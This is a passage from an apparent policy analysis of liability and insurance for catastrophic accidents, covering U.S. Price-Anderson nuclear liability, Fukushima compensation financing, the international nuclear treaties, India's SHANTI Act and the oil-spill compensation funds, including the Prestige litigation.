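The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, published in 2008, defined the subsidy as the extra premium that an operator would have to pay for full cover. But nobody sells full cover, so economists have had to infer its price. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a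 factor of four to ten. The budget office's own estimate was far lower than either the original or the corrected figure.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Cap at the time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $560 million | Insurance premiums |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $6–15 million (implied) | $560 million | The same premiums, reinterpreted |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | About $10 billion | Engineering studies |

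Part of the difference comes from the change in the cap. A $10 billion limit excludes far fewer losses than a $560 million limit, so the value of the limit should have fallen. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, gives the 1990 paper's estimate as $32 million in 2001 dollars, presumably for the higher cap that Congress set in 1988.

The methods also differ. Dubin and Rothwell began with the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/(1 + (x/a)^b). The premiums and the NRC estimate determine a and b. Adding up this chance over all losses above the cap gives the average yearly damage that the cap excludes.

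This procedure uses the price of small losses to estimate the cost of very large ones. Today a single-reactor plant pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover, or $2,200 for each million. At the same rate, insuring the $33.7 billion left over in the example would cost $74 million a year. That must be too high, since losses of that size are much rarer, but the size of the overestimate depends almost entirely on the curve. A mistake about what the premiums cover moves one of the two points that fix the curve, and so changes the estimate for large accidents.

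The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy without using insurance premiums. It took the NRC's estimates of how often fatal accidents would occur at the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a government model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The published explanation does not show how the office reached its estimate of $600,000 a year. It describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which would cost only $15,000 a year on average. The office warned that its estimate was not precise. Its more robust finding was that even a subsidy ten times as large would add only about 1% to the cost of power from a new plant.

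Any such estimate depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $50 billion accident, the expected loss above the cap would be $3.4 million a year. At 1 in a million, it would be $34,000. Ninety-five reactors running for 50 years would provide fewer than 5,000 reactor-years of experience, far too few to tell these two probabilities apart.

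Experience casts some doubt on the highest estimate and makes the lower ones more plausible. At $60 million each, the 80 reactors of 1982 would have been receiving $4.8 billion a year in free cover, yet no accident has ever cost more than the first layer. The highest estimate could still be right, because one huge accident could outweigh decades without one, and insurers charge extra for risks they cannot measure.

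Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, has also argued, in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?*, that the industry received no direct subsidy from the Act. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes this conclusion and summarises the reasoning. Without the Act, a nuclear company would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if damages exceeded its assets, so victims would collect less than they would now. This is a good defence of the pool, because it shows that Price-Anderson treats victims better than the alternative. But bankruptcy is also a cap that nobody pays for, so the comparison doesn't show whether operators pay for the risk they create. The defence is also weaker for a rich operator, which could pay far more than the $166 million per reactor that it owes the pool.

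The cap is therefore a subsidy, though probably a small one per unit of electricity. The industry still regards it as a condition for building new reactors. Companies should be able to pay $600,000 a year, the estimated value of the protection, but they probably can't buy it at anything near that price because insurers will not commit tens of billions of dollars to a single accident. The government gives the industry a certainty that no private firm sells, and an estimate of average losses leaves out most of the value of that certainty.

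### Insurers and rivals as inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants it covers and gives the owners reports and recommendations. Insurers in other industries often hesitate to do this, since competitors can copy their advice and customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. American Nuclear Insurers faces neither problem, because nuclear operators must have this cover and only one pool sells it.

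The separate insurance for cleaning up a damaged site comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by nuclear utilities. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO does its own inspections and spreads good practice between plants. NEIL is currently the only provider of this compulsory insurance, so a company can hardly run a reactor without accepting inspections by an organisation its competitors belong to.

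Operators probably listen because an accident at one plant can hurt them all, rather than to save on insurance. *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an industry in which one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all the others. Under the pool, a company with ten reactors would also owe about $1.6 billion for a disaster at another company's plant. By comparison, if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $1 million a day, so even a 50% discount on its liability premium would be worth about half a day's output.

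Rees also found that INPO could use this shared interest against a stubborn member. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts a case from the book in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout, who wants to adapt parts of this system for AI, reports that both Rees and J. E. Gudgel, in a 2022 study, judged INPO very effective.

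These case studies show how INPO changes a company's behaviour better than they show how much safer it has made reactors. There is no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and utilities had strong commercial reasons to run their reactors more reliably, so INPO's effect is hard to isolate. Trout lists the constant threat of government regulation among the reasons the industry policed itself. If that is right, INPO's success depended partly on a strong regulator.

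### The extension to 2065

The government's authority to bring new reactors into the system expires unless Congress renews it, but existing reactors stay covered for as long as they operate. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the authority by ten years, half the usual length, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended the authority by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

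Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but it has given up a renewal deadline that was useful for revising the pool. It created the pool in 1975 and enlarged it in 1988 and 2005, each time in a law that renewed the Act. Adjustments every five years will keep inflation from eroding each reactor's contribution, but they will not replace the contributions of reactors that close.

Some new designs would fall under the 1957 arrangement, including its $560 million cap, because reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant designed by NuScale Power, with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Under the rules in force in early 2025, one insurance policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, and the federal government would pay the next $486 million. Victims of an accident that exceeded this total would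 have to turn to Congress. The plant would produce 462 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large conventional reactor, but 29 times as much money would be available for claims after an accident at the large reactor. The NRC has been studying whether to require more cover for small reactors.

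## Fukushima and the nuclear conventions: unlimited liability financed by the state

Unlike American law, Japanese law does not cap what a reactor owner can owe for an accident. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), soon owed more than it could pay. The government kept the company in business and advanced the money to compensate victims, and it will not recover all of that money before 2050.

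### What the 1961 law required

Japan passed its nuclear compensation law in 1961 to protect victims and help the industry develop. A country profile by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) describes the operator's liability as strict, exclusive and unlimited. Exclusive liability is the fullest form of channelling, because victims can claim only from the operator. In 2016, a Tokyo court dismissed a suit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied Fukushima's reactors.

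The law also made operators keep money ready for claims. Japan doubled the required amount from 60 billion to 120 billion yen in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*. At 150 yen to the dollar, 120 billion yen is $800 million. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid out 97 times that amount. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes, so the state had agreed, for a fee, to pay the first 120 billion yen if an earthquake caused an accident, and it did so after Fukushima. Above that amount, the law allowed but did not require the government to help an operator if parliament approved.

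Unlimited liability had one large exception. OECD NEA's *Japan Nuclear Damage Compensation Act* excuses the operator if the cause is "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". If the exception had applied, TEPCO would have owed nothing, and victims would have depended on whatever relief the government chose to give.

The magnitude 9 earthquake and huge tsunami could plausibly have qualified as an exceptional natural disaster, which would have exempted TEPCO from liability. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, told a parliamentary committee that they should not qualify, because a disaster of that scale had happened before and the risk was known. Japan had not treated the 1995 Kobe earthquake, which killed more than 5,000 people, as exceptional enough either. TEPCO could have asked a court to decide but never did. By then it needed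 the government's help, so it was in a poor position to argue.

### How the state kept TEPCO alive

A company with unlimited liability can still run out of money. The government could have let TEPCO go bankrupt, but Japanese law put its bondholders ahead of accident victims, who might have collected very little. TEPCO also supplied electricity to the Tokyo region and had three wrecked reactors to look after.

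Parliament instead created a public corporation in August 2011 to finance the compensation. Its purpose, under the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2011), is to help nuclear operators compensate victims promptly and appropriately. The state gives the corporation special bonds. When TEPCO needs money for claims, the corporation cashes some of the bonds and passes the money on. TEPCO does not record this money as a debt. Doing so would have made it insolvent. It pays the corporation yearly contributions, and the corporation hands its profits to the treasury.

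In 2012 the corporation also bought 1 trillion yen of TEPCO shares, which gave it slightly more than half the votes. TEPCO's old shareholders lost most of their investment, but its banks and bondholders got their money back. Lenders to other nuclear utilities could reasonably conclude from the rescue that they had less to fear, and so less reason to monitor the risks those companies took.

The system did pay victims. TEPCO had paid about 1.33 trillion yen by late October 2012, less than 20 months after the accident, according to the OECD NEA (2019). By March 2026 the total had reached 11.68 trillion yen, according to a November 2026 report by Japan's Board of Audit (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026). Of this, 7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and 3.74 trillion went to public authorities, which had cleaned up contaminated land and billed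 TEPCO for it.

Victims also benefited from the lack of a cap. After evacuees won higher damages in court, a government committee widened its compensation guidelines in December 2022, and TEPCO opened a new round of payments to about 1.48 million people. By March 2026 it had paid 1.37 million of them a total of 348 billion yen. TEPCO's liability grew as the guidelines widened, whereas Bhopal's victims had to share a fixed sum. However, TEPCO has not managed to send claim forms to around 60,000 people, mostly because it does not know where they live, and they may not know they are entitled to compensation.

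### Who finally pays

The official estimate of the total cost was 6 trillion yen in 2011–12. It rose to 11 trillion in 2013, 21.5 trillion in 2016 and 23.4 trillion in 2023. METI's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023), a paper from Japan's economy ministry, divides the latest figure as follows:

| Cost | Trillion yen | Who is meant to pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | 9.2 | TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities |
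| Decontamination | 4.0 | The state, out of the profit on its TEPCO shares |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 | The state's energy budget |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |

The table leaves out most of the decontamination in the worst-affected areas, which taxpayers fund directly.

TEPCO will bear about 17 trillion yen of the total, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). That figure appears to count the profit on the shares as TEPCO's money, since 17 trillion is roughly the sum of 8 trillion for decommissioning, 4 trillion from the shares and about 5 trillion in contributions. But a public body owns the shares, so any gain in their price belongs to taxpayers, and spending it on decontamination costs them 4 trillion yen they could have used for something else. If the profit is counted as taxpayers' money, TEPCO pays about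 13 trillion, taxpayers about 6 trillion, and the other utilities and their customers the remaining 4 trillion.

Japan's nuclear operators together pay 194.6 billion yen a year in general contributions. TEPCO pays 67.5 billion of this, and the other companies, which had nothing to do with the accident, pay 127.1 billion. TEPCO alone also owes a special contribution, which depends on its finances. It was 40 billion yen for fiscal 2025, so the other companies together paid more than TEPCO did that year. For fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed TEPCO into a loss, the special contribution was zero.

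This works like the American pool of retrospective premiums, except that Japan wrote the rules after the accident. The companies had not agreed beforehand to share the risk and had no chance to make inspections of TEPCO's plants a condition of sharing it. They can recover general contributions through electricity prices. In 2020 Japan also began adding part of the compensation cost to the charge for using the grid, so customers contribute even if they buy from a company that owns no reactors.

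The state is slow to recover its money. By March 2026 the corporation had passed 11.5 trillion yen to TEPCO, and the treasury had received 3.58 trillion of it back. The Board of Audit calculated when repayment of the full 15.4 trillion yen in bonds would finish under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Repayment ends (fiscal year) | TEPCO's total contributions (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Official targets met | 2050 | 5.1 |
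| Share profit stays low | 2059 | 6.6 |
| Special contribution stays low | 2054 | 4.5 |
| Both stay low | 2065 | 5.6 |

The official targets require the corporation to sell its shares for an average of 1,500 yen. The shares traded at an average of 615 yen in fiscal 2025, and at that price the profit would be about 1 trillion yen instead of 4 trillion. In the third row, where the special contribution stays low while the share price recovers, TEPCO pays 0.6 trillion yen less overall, because the other utilities go on paying for longer and make up the difference. The state faces a trade-off each year, because a larger special contribution puts more of the cost on the company that caused the accident but also makes its shares worth less.

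None of these projections includes interest. The state borrows from banks, one year at a time, to turn its bonds into cash, and taxpayers pay the interest. With Japanese rates near zero, the interest came to only 51 billion yen in the first fifteen years. At the average rate of March 2026, 1.29%, it would be 102 billion yen a year.

TEPCO is supposed to find about 500 billion yen a year for the accident, but *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026), an editorial in The Japan News, doubts that it can. The company expected a net loss of 641 billion yen in the year to March 2026. Its main hope is the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, where each restarted reactor should add about 100 billion yen to yearly profits. A reactor there restarted in January 2026 but soon shut down again after a malfunction. The government thus has a large financial interest in TEPCO running reactors, which is uncomfortable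 because the state also licenses them, even though the safety regulator is formally independent.

The 8 trillion yen for decommissioning is the least reliable figure. According to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the reactors contain about 880 tonnes of melted fuel debris, and the first two attempts to collect samples brought out less than 4 grams. Full-scale removal at one reactor will start in fiscal 2037 at the earliest. *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Board of Audit has warned that the work may cost considerably more than planned. TEPCO is formally responsible for the excess, but if it can't pay, the state would have to choose between paying and leaving the debris where it is.

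After the accident, Japan's power companies asked for a cap on their liability, with the government paying everything above it. The industry association JAIF reports that reformers rejected this because local residents and the wider public would not accept an operator escaping full responsibility. When parliament revised the law in 2018, it kept unlimited liability but left the required financial security at 120 billion yen, so the operator would probably need another government rescue after the next accident.

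### The state and the directors in court

Evacuees also sued the government for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. They pointed to an official 2002 assessment that a large earthquake could strike off the coast, and to TEPCO's 2008 calculation that the resulting tsunami could flood the site. Lower courts disagreed about whether the state was at fault.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court decided by three votes to one that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it had calculated. The actual tsunami was much larger and came from a wider range of directions, so the wall would not have stopped the flood. The dissenting judge thought the government should also have required watertight doors and similar protection, which could have kept the emergency power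 running. The majority's argument makes it hard to hold any regulator liable for a disaster larger than the forecasts, even if cheap precautions might have worked.

In January 2026 the Court dismissed appeals in nine more group actions. That August, 176 evacuees who had moved to Hokkaido dropped their claims against the state and settled with TEPCO, according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). TEPCO apologised. The parties did not disclose the amount, but the evacuees' leader called it far from enough and said they were too exhausted to continue. The rulings mean that the state owes no damages for wrongdoing, although it finances compensation as a lender and an owner.

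TEPCO's shareholders sued its former managers on the company's behalf, and in 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.3 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. The money would have gone to TEPCO rather than directly to victims, and the four could have paid only a tiny fraction of it. The award mattered more as a warning to other directors, who might take safety more seriously if they could lose their homes and savings.

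In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court removed that warning by overturning the award, ruling that the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a tsunami. This fits awkwardly with Edano's 2011 statement that the risk was known, but does not contradict it, since a risk can be known in general without giving managers enough reason to halt a plant. The combined result is that the company owes trillions for the disaster and no individual had to pay anything.

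### What the treaties promise

Most countries with reactors follow a liability model shared by several treaties. OECD slides (2012) list its main features: strict liability, legal channelling to the operator, a cap on liability, compulsory financial security and a time limit for claims. The treaties also send all claims to the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, and forbid that country to treat foreign victims worse than its own.

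The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly western European countries, and the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 adds public money for compensation in those that join it. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has members in eastern Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted in 1997, is open to members of either system and to countries with similar national laws. Japan belonged to none of these treaties in 2011. It joined the 1997 convention in 2015, which brought that convention into force.

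The revised Paris and Brussels conventions have applied since January 2022. Suppose a reactor has an accident costing €5 billion, in a member state that requires only the minimum operator liability.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator and its insurers | €700 million |
| Second | The state where the plant is | €500 million |
| Third | All Brussels member states together | €300 million |
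| Remainder | Nobody under the treaties | €3.5 billion |

Each country's share of the third layer depends mostly on the capacity of its reactors and partly on the size of its economy. The layer is therefore a pool of states, rather like the American pool of companies but far smaller. Member states can impose greater liability on operators, and Germany and Switzerland have made it unlimited. The revision also removed the exemption for exceptional natural disasters, so a European operator could not use the defence available to TEPCO under Japanese law.

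The other treaties guarantee less. The original Vienna Convention let countries limit an operator's liability to $5 million at the 1963 value of gold. A 1997 revision raised the minimum to 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or roughly $400 million. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation also starts at 300 million SDR and adds a fund that all members pay into after an accident. Half of this fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

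TEPCO has paid 11.68 trillion yen (about $78 billion) in compensation for Fukushima, dozens of times the €1.5 billion available under the most generous treaty. The treaties are more useful for settling whom to sue and where, and for getting the first payments to victims.

### Chernobyl and the neighbours

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet Union belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties, so foreign victims had no insurer or fund to claim from, and no court was bound to hear them. The Soviet state operated the plant and could claim immunity if sued in another country.

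After the Chernobyl accident, governments elsewhere in Europe compensated their own people. In upland Britain, rain washed radioactive caesium into the pastures, and restrictions on selling sheep eventually affected nearly 10,000 farms. The last restrictions ended in 2012. Sweden compensated its reindeer herders, and West Germany compensated its farmers. Several governments reserved the right to claim from the Soviet Union, but none brought a formal claim, and the Soviet Union paid them nothing. Some may have worried about setting a precedent, since they also had reactors near borders.

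Chernobyl's largest international burden fell on Belarus, which became independent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The plant was in Ukraine, but Belarus had received more of the fallout than any other Soviet republic. It had a vast contaminated area and no foreign operator from which to claim compensation, and it spent more than a fifth of its national budget on the consequences in 1991.

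Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would not have helped much. A handful of claims could have used up the required minimum of $5 million, and the convention did not protect people in Paris Convention countries, such as West Germany. A protocol adopted in 1988 extended protection between the two conventions for states that joined it. Ukraine and Russia have since joined the Vienna Convention, but China, which builds more reactors than any other country, had joined none of these treaties by 2025, so its neighbours would still have to rely on diplomacy.

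### India and the suppliers' liability

India's nuclear liability law departed from the treaties in how it treated suppliers. Parliament passed it in 2010, a few months after an Indian court gave light sentences to managers over the Bhopal leak. The law made the operator strictly liable up to 15 billion rupees and gave it a right of recourse against a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, this right existed even if the supply contract did not mention it. The treaties normally allow recourse only if a written contract provides for it or someone causes the damage on purpose.

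Suppliers disliked the rule, and ThePrint describes it as a major obstacle to private companies taking up nuclear projects. But an operator could recover from suppliers only what it had paid, so they faced at most about $170 million, which would hurt General Electric without threatening its survival. Suppliers had more to fear from another section of the Act, which preserved victims' ordinary claims under other laws without clearly excluding claims against suppliers. Those claims had no cap.

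The SHANTI Act, which received the president's assent on 20 December 2025, replaced the 2010 law and ended the state's monopoly on nuclear power generation, as Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, explains. It leaves operators with recourse only under a written contract or against someone who intended the damage. A second summary on Mondaq lists the new caps, which depend on how much heat a reactor produces:

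| Reactor's thermal power | Operator's cap | Change from 15 billion rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | 30 billion rupees ($340 million) | Doubled |
| 1,500–3,600 MW | 15 billion rupees ($170 million) | None |
| 750–1,500 MW | 7.5 billion rupees ($85 million) | Halved |
| 150–750 MW | 3 billion rupees ($34 million) | Cut by 80% |
| Up to 150 MW | 1 billion rupees ($11 million) | Cut by 93% |

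The doubled maximum that accounts of the law often mention applies to none of India's present reactors, which are all too small. For smaller reactors, the operator now owes less than before. The government pays the difference between the operator's cap and an overall limit of 300 million SDR, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). That difference is less than $100 million for the largest reactors and almost the whole 300 million SDR for the smallest. The government also pays if a grave natural disaster or armed conflict causes the accident, according to Down To Earth. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* notes that, beyond the overall limit, India could draw on the international fund of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which it joined in 2016.

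Supporters say the change will attract the investment India needs to reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047 and bring the country into line with others, a point that The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* makes. CSIS's *Back in Play* says American companies can now compete to supply reactors and fuel, but doubts that a nuclear boom will follow, because renewable energy with storage is usually cheaper. Removing suppliers' liability will not change that price difference.

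Critics of the SHANTI Act object that a company whose faulty part causes a disaster can escape liability. The Wire also points out that the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters it assigns to its own claims bodies, and argues that this ends victims' ordinary lawsuits against operators. The Morning Context's *The SHANTI Act and the quiet transfer of nuclear liability* (2025) says taxpayers will have to pay when something goes wrong.

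The critics have a stronger case about operators than about suppliers. Under the old law the operator was a state company, so the public would have paid for an accident whatever the cap, and the right of recourse could have recovered only a modest sum. Private companies can now be operators, and India's largest conglomerates could pay many times the $340 million cap, so the cap does weaken deterrence for them. Japan's unlimited liability at least put everything TEPCO owned at risk before the state stepped in.

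## Oil spills: shipowners, cargo receivers and a company able to pay

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, struck a reef off south-west England and polluted beaches in Britain and France. American law let shipowners limit their liability to the value of whatever survived the accident, so the owner asked a court in New York to set its liability at $50, the value of one lifeboat. Britain and France eventually got £3 million after seizing another of the company's tankers.

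Maritime countries responded with two treaties that divide the cost of tanker spills between shipowners, under the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, and the companies that receive the oil, under the Fund Convention of 1971. New versions agreed in 1992 have replaced both. The United States did not join and passed its own law, under which BP paid far more for one accident than the treaties have provided in total.

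### Three layers of money

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the intergovernmental body that pays the upper layers of compensation, publish the treaty texts in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). Under the treaties, a tanker's registered owner is strictly liable except when the damage results from war, an extraordinary natural disaster, sabotage or badly maintained navigation lights. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors unless those people caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. The owner can still seek reimbursement from anyone else at fault.

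Like the nuclear treaties, these treaties set their limits in special drawing rights (SDR), whose value depends on a basket of dollars, euros, yuan, yen and pounds. The table uses a rate of about $1.365 per SDR, from an IOPC Funds brochure (2017).

| Layer | Who pays | Total available, including lower layers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner and its insurer | 4.5–89.8 million SDR ($6–123 million), depending on the ship |
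| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers | 203 million SDR ($277 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in countries that join it | 750 million SDR ($1.02 billion) |

The owner's limit starts at 4.51 million SDR and rises by 631 SDR for each unit of tonnage above 5,000, reaching its maximum at about 140,000 units. A limit based on a ship's size is easy to insure but predicts the damage poorly, since a small tanker full of heavy fuel oil can ruin a long stretch of coast.

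Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt or has broken the policy's terms, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct. These protections matter because shipping groups often put each tanker in a separate company, which may own nothing of value once its ship has sunk.

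The 1992 Fund pays when damage exceeds the owner's limit, when the owner and its insurer cannot pay, or when the owner has a valid defence such as an extraordinary natural disaster. It raises the money from every company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member country in a year. More than 420 companies contribute, according to IOPC Funds (2023). For a large spill, each company's share depends on how much oil it received in the year before the accident, so the fund is largely a retrospective pool, like the one for American reactor owners.

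The levy is small for each contributor. A tanker of 42,820 tons has an owner's limit of about $39 million today, so a spill that used up the second layer would cost oil receivers about $238 million, or about 17 cents for each of the roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of oil that member countries import a year. A company that hires well-kept ships pays the same rate as one that hires the cheapest available, so the levy gives neither a reason to choose safer ships.

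Governments do not have to put any money into these layers, though a government can choose to pay its companies' contributions itself. They must check that tankers using their ports are insured and make sure that oil receivers pay their levies. They also vote on how the Funds handle claims. The treaties do not provide any compensation above the ceiling.

A government can still help victims by agreeing to be paid after them. When claims exceed the money available, every claimant receives the same percentage of their claim, and the state's clean-up bill is often the largest claim. After the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, the French government and the oil company Total agreed to be paid last. IOPC Funds' *Incidents 2009* (2010) shows that the other claimants had been receiving 100% of their approved losses since April 2003.

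By 2025 the Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion in all. They can handle many small claims, and settled about 34,000 after the *Princess Empress* spill of 2023 in the Philippines. But IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns of a growing "dark fleet" of unsafe and uninsured tankers. If such a ship causes a spill, oil receivers may have to pay the owner's share as well as their own.

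### The *Prestige*

The tanker *Prestige* broke up off north-west Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Supplementary Fund did not exist yet, and the other limits were lower than they are now. IOPC Funds (2022) set out the final figures:

| | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Pollution damage awarded by Spain's Supreme Court | 885.0 |
| Environmental and moral damage awarded | 554.1 |
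| **Total awarded** | **1,439.1** |
| Owner's insurer, up to the owner's limit | 22.8 |
| 1992 Fund | 148.7 |
| **Total available under the treaties** | **171.5** |

The treaties provided 12% of the total award. They cover environmental damage only if someone spends a reasonable amount on restoring the environment, so the Fund did not cover the 554 million. The Fund calculated that claimants in the Spanish case should receive 15.22% of what the court had awarded them.

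The Spanish government's own claim had reached €662.5 million by 2005 (IOPC Funds, 2005). The government received about €115 million from the Fund and undertook to pay all the claimants in Spain (IOPC Funds, 2016). In France, the government again let other claimants be paid first, which raised payments to people who settled their claims there to 30% of their losses. Spain now belongs to the Supplementary Fund, and a ceiling on compensation of about $1 billion would come close to covering the €885 million of pollution damage, before allowing for inflation.

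Spain tried to recover more by removing the cap on the owner's liability. Under the 1992 convention, an owner loses the cap only if it personally caused the damage, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such damage was likely. Under the 1969 version, the owner's own fault was enough. In January 2016 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the owner of the *Prestige* had lost its cap. Such a ruling helps victims only if the owner has assets, because the convention lets the insurer keep the cap even when the owner loses it.

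The court avoided this by applying Spain's criminal code, which makes insurers liable for damage caused by a crime. It found the ship's captain guilty of damaging the environment and held the insurer, the London P&I Club, liable for up to $1 billion, the limit of its policy. London P&I Club (2017) objected that Spain was bypassing an international convention, and the convention's text supports the insurer on this point. But the insurer had sold $1 billion of cover, and people on the coast could reasonably wonder why only €22.8 million of it was available to them.

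Two clauses in the insurance contract made it hard to collect from the club. Disputes had to go to arbitration in London, and the club owed nothing until the owner had paid the victims ("pay to be paid"). The convention overrides such clauses for claims within the owner's limit, but Spain was claiming above it. A London arbitrator upheld both clauses in 2013, but in 2019 a Spanish court ordered the club to pay Spain and France about €855 million. The European Union's highest court sided with Spain in 2022, but English judges still refused to enforce the order, most recently in December 2024, according to Diario de Arousa's *A xustiza británica denega a España a indemnización polo 'Prestige'*.

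On 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Spain and France had broken the arbitration clause by suing in Spain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Full Steam Ahead* (2026) explains that both countries must compensate the insurance club for its legal costs and repay whatever it loses under the Spanish judgment. If Spain seized the club's money elsewhere in Europe, it would owe the same amount back under English law. La Voz de Galicia's *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige* (2026) reports that, almost 24 years after the spill, Spain may have to pay the club millions.

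Attempts to recover money from third parties have also produced little. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society (a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition), for missing corrosion in the *Prestige*. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 2012 because Spain had not shown recklessness. The Fund and the French government brought their own cases in France, where the society claimed immunity as an agent of the Bahamas, the ship's flag state. The Fund's case was still in dispute in 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*.

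### The shipowners' mutuals

The London P&I Club is one of twelve large mutuals that together insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. P&I stands for "protection and indemnity", which means cover for a shipowner's liabilities to others. The twelve clubs share large claims. Under the arrangements in Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27*, they would divide a $1 billion oil spill as follows:

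| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The owner's club | First $10 million |
| All twelve clubs together | Next $90 million |
| Outside reinsurers, with some help from the clubs' own reinsurance company | Remaining $900 million |

Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion. For most other claims, reinsurance continues to $3.35 billion, after which the clubs can demand extra payments from their members. In 2024 the *Dali*, a container ship, brought down a bridge in Baltimore. Insurance Business' *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* reports that about $300 million of reinsurance remains for the resulting claims before members would have to contribute. One reinsurer refused to pay $180 million, and the clubs covered that amount until it agreed to pay.

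Sharing claims gives each club a reason to police its members, because its share of the pooled claims rises with its own record of large losses. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) attributes the club's relatively low share, 7.63%, to its good recent record. Clubs survey ships, particularly older ones, and can demand repairs or refuse cover. They also require members to keep their ships certified by a recognised classification society.

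Insurance through shipowners' clubs is better for deterrence than the oil receivers' levy, which does not vary with safety. But the *Prestige* had both a club's insurance and a classification society's approval despite being 26 years old. The clubs' members bear little of a very large loss, because outside reinsurers pay most of it. Owners who cannot meet a club's standards can buy doubtful insurance elsewhere or sail without any.

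### Deepwater Horizon

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Act covers offshore wells as well as ships, whereas the treaties cover only ships. It makes the responsible companies strictly liable and caps what they owe, but the cap is easier to break than the treaty cap because a company loses it through gross negligence or by violating a federal safety regulation. Individual states can also impose unlimited liability under their own laws. The Act also made a trust fund available, financed mainly by a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. The fund pays for clean-up and unpaid claims, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

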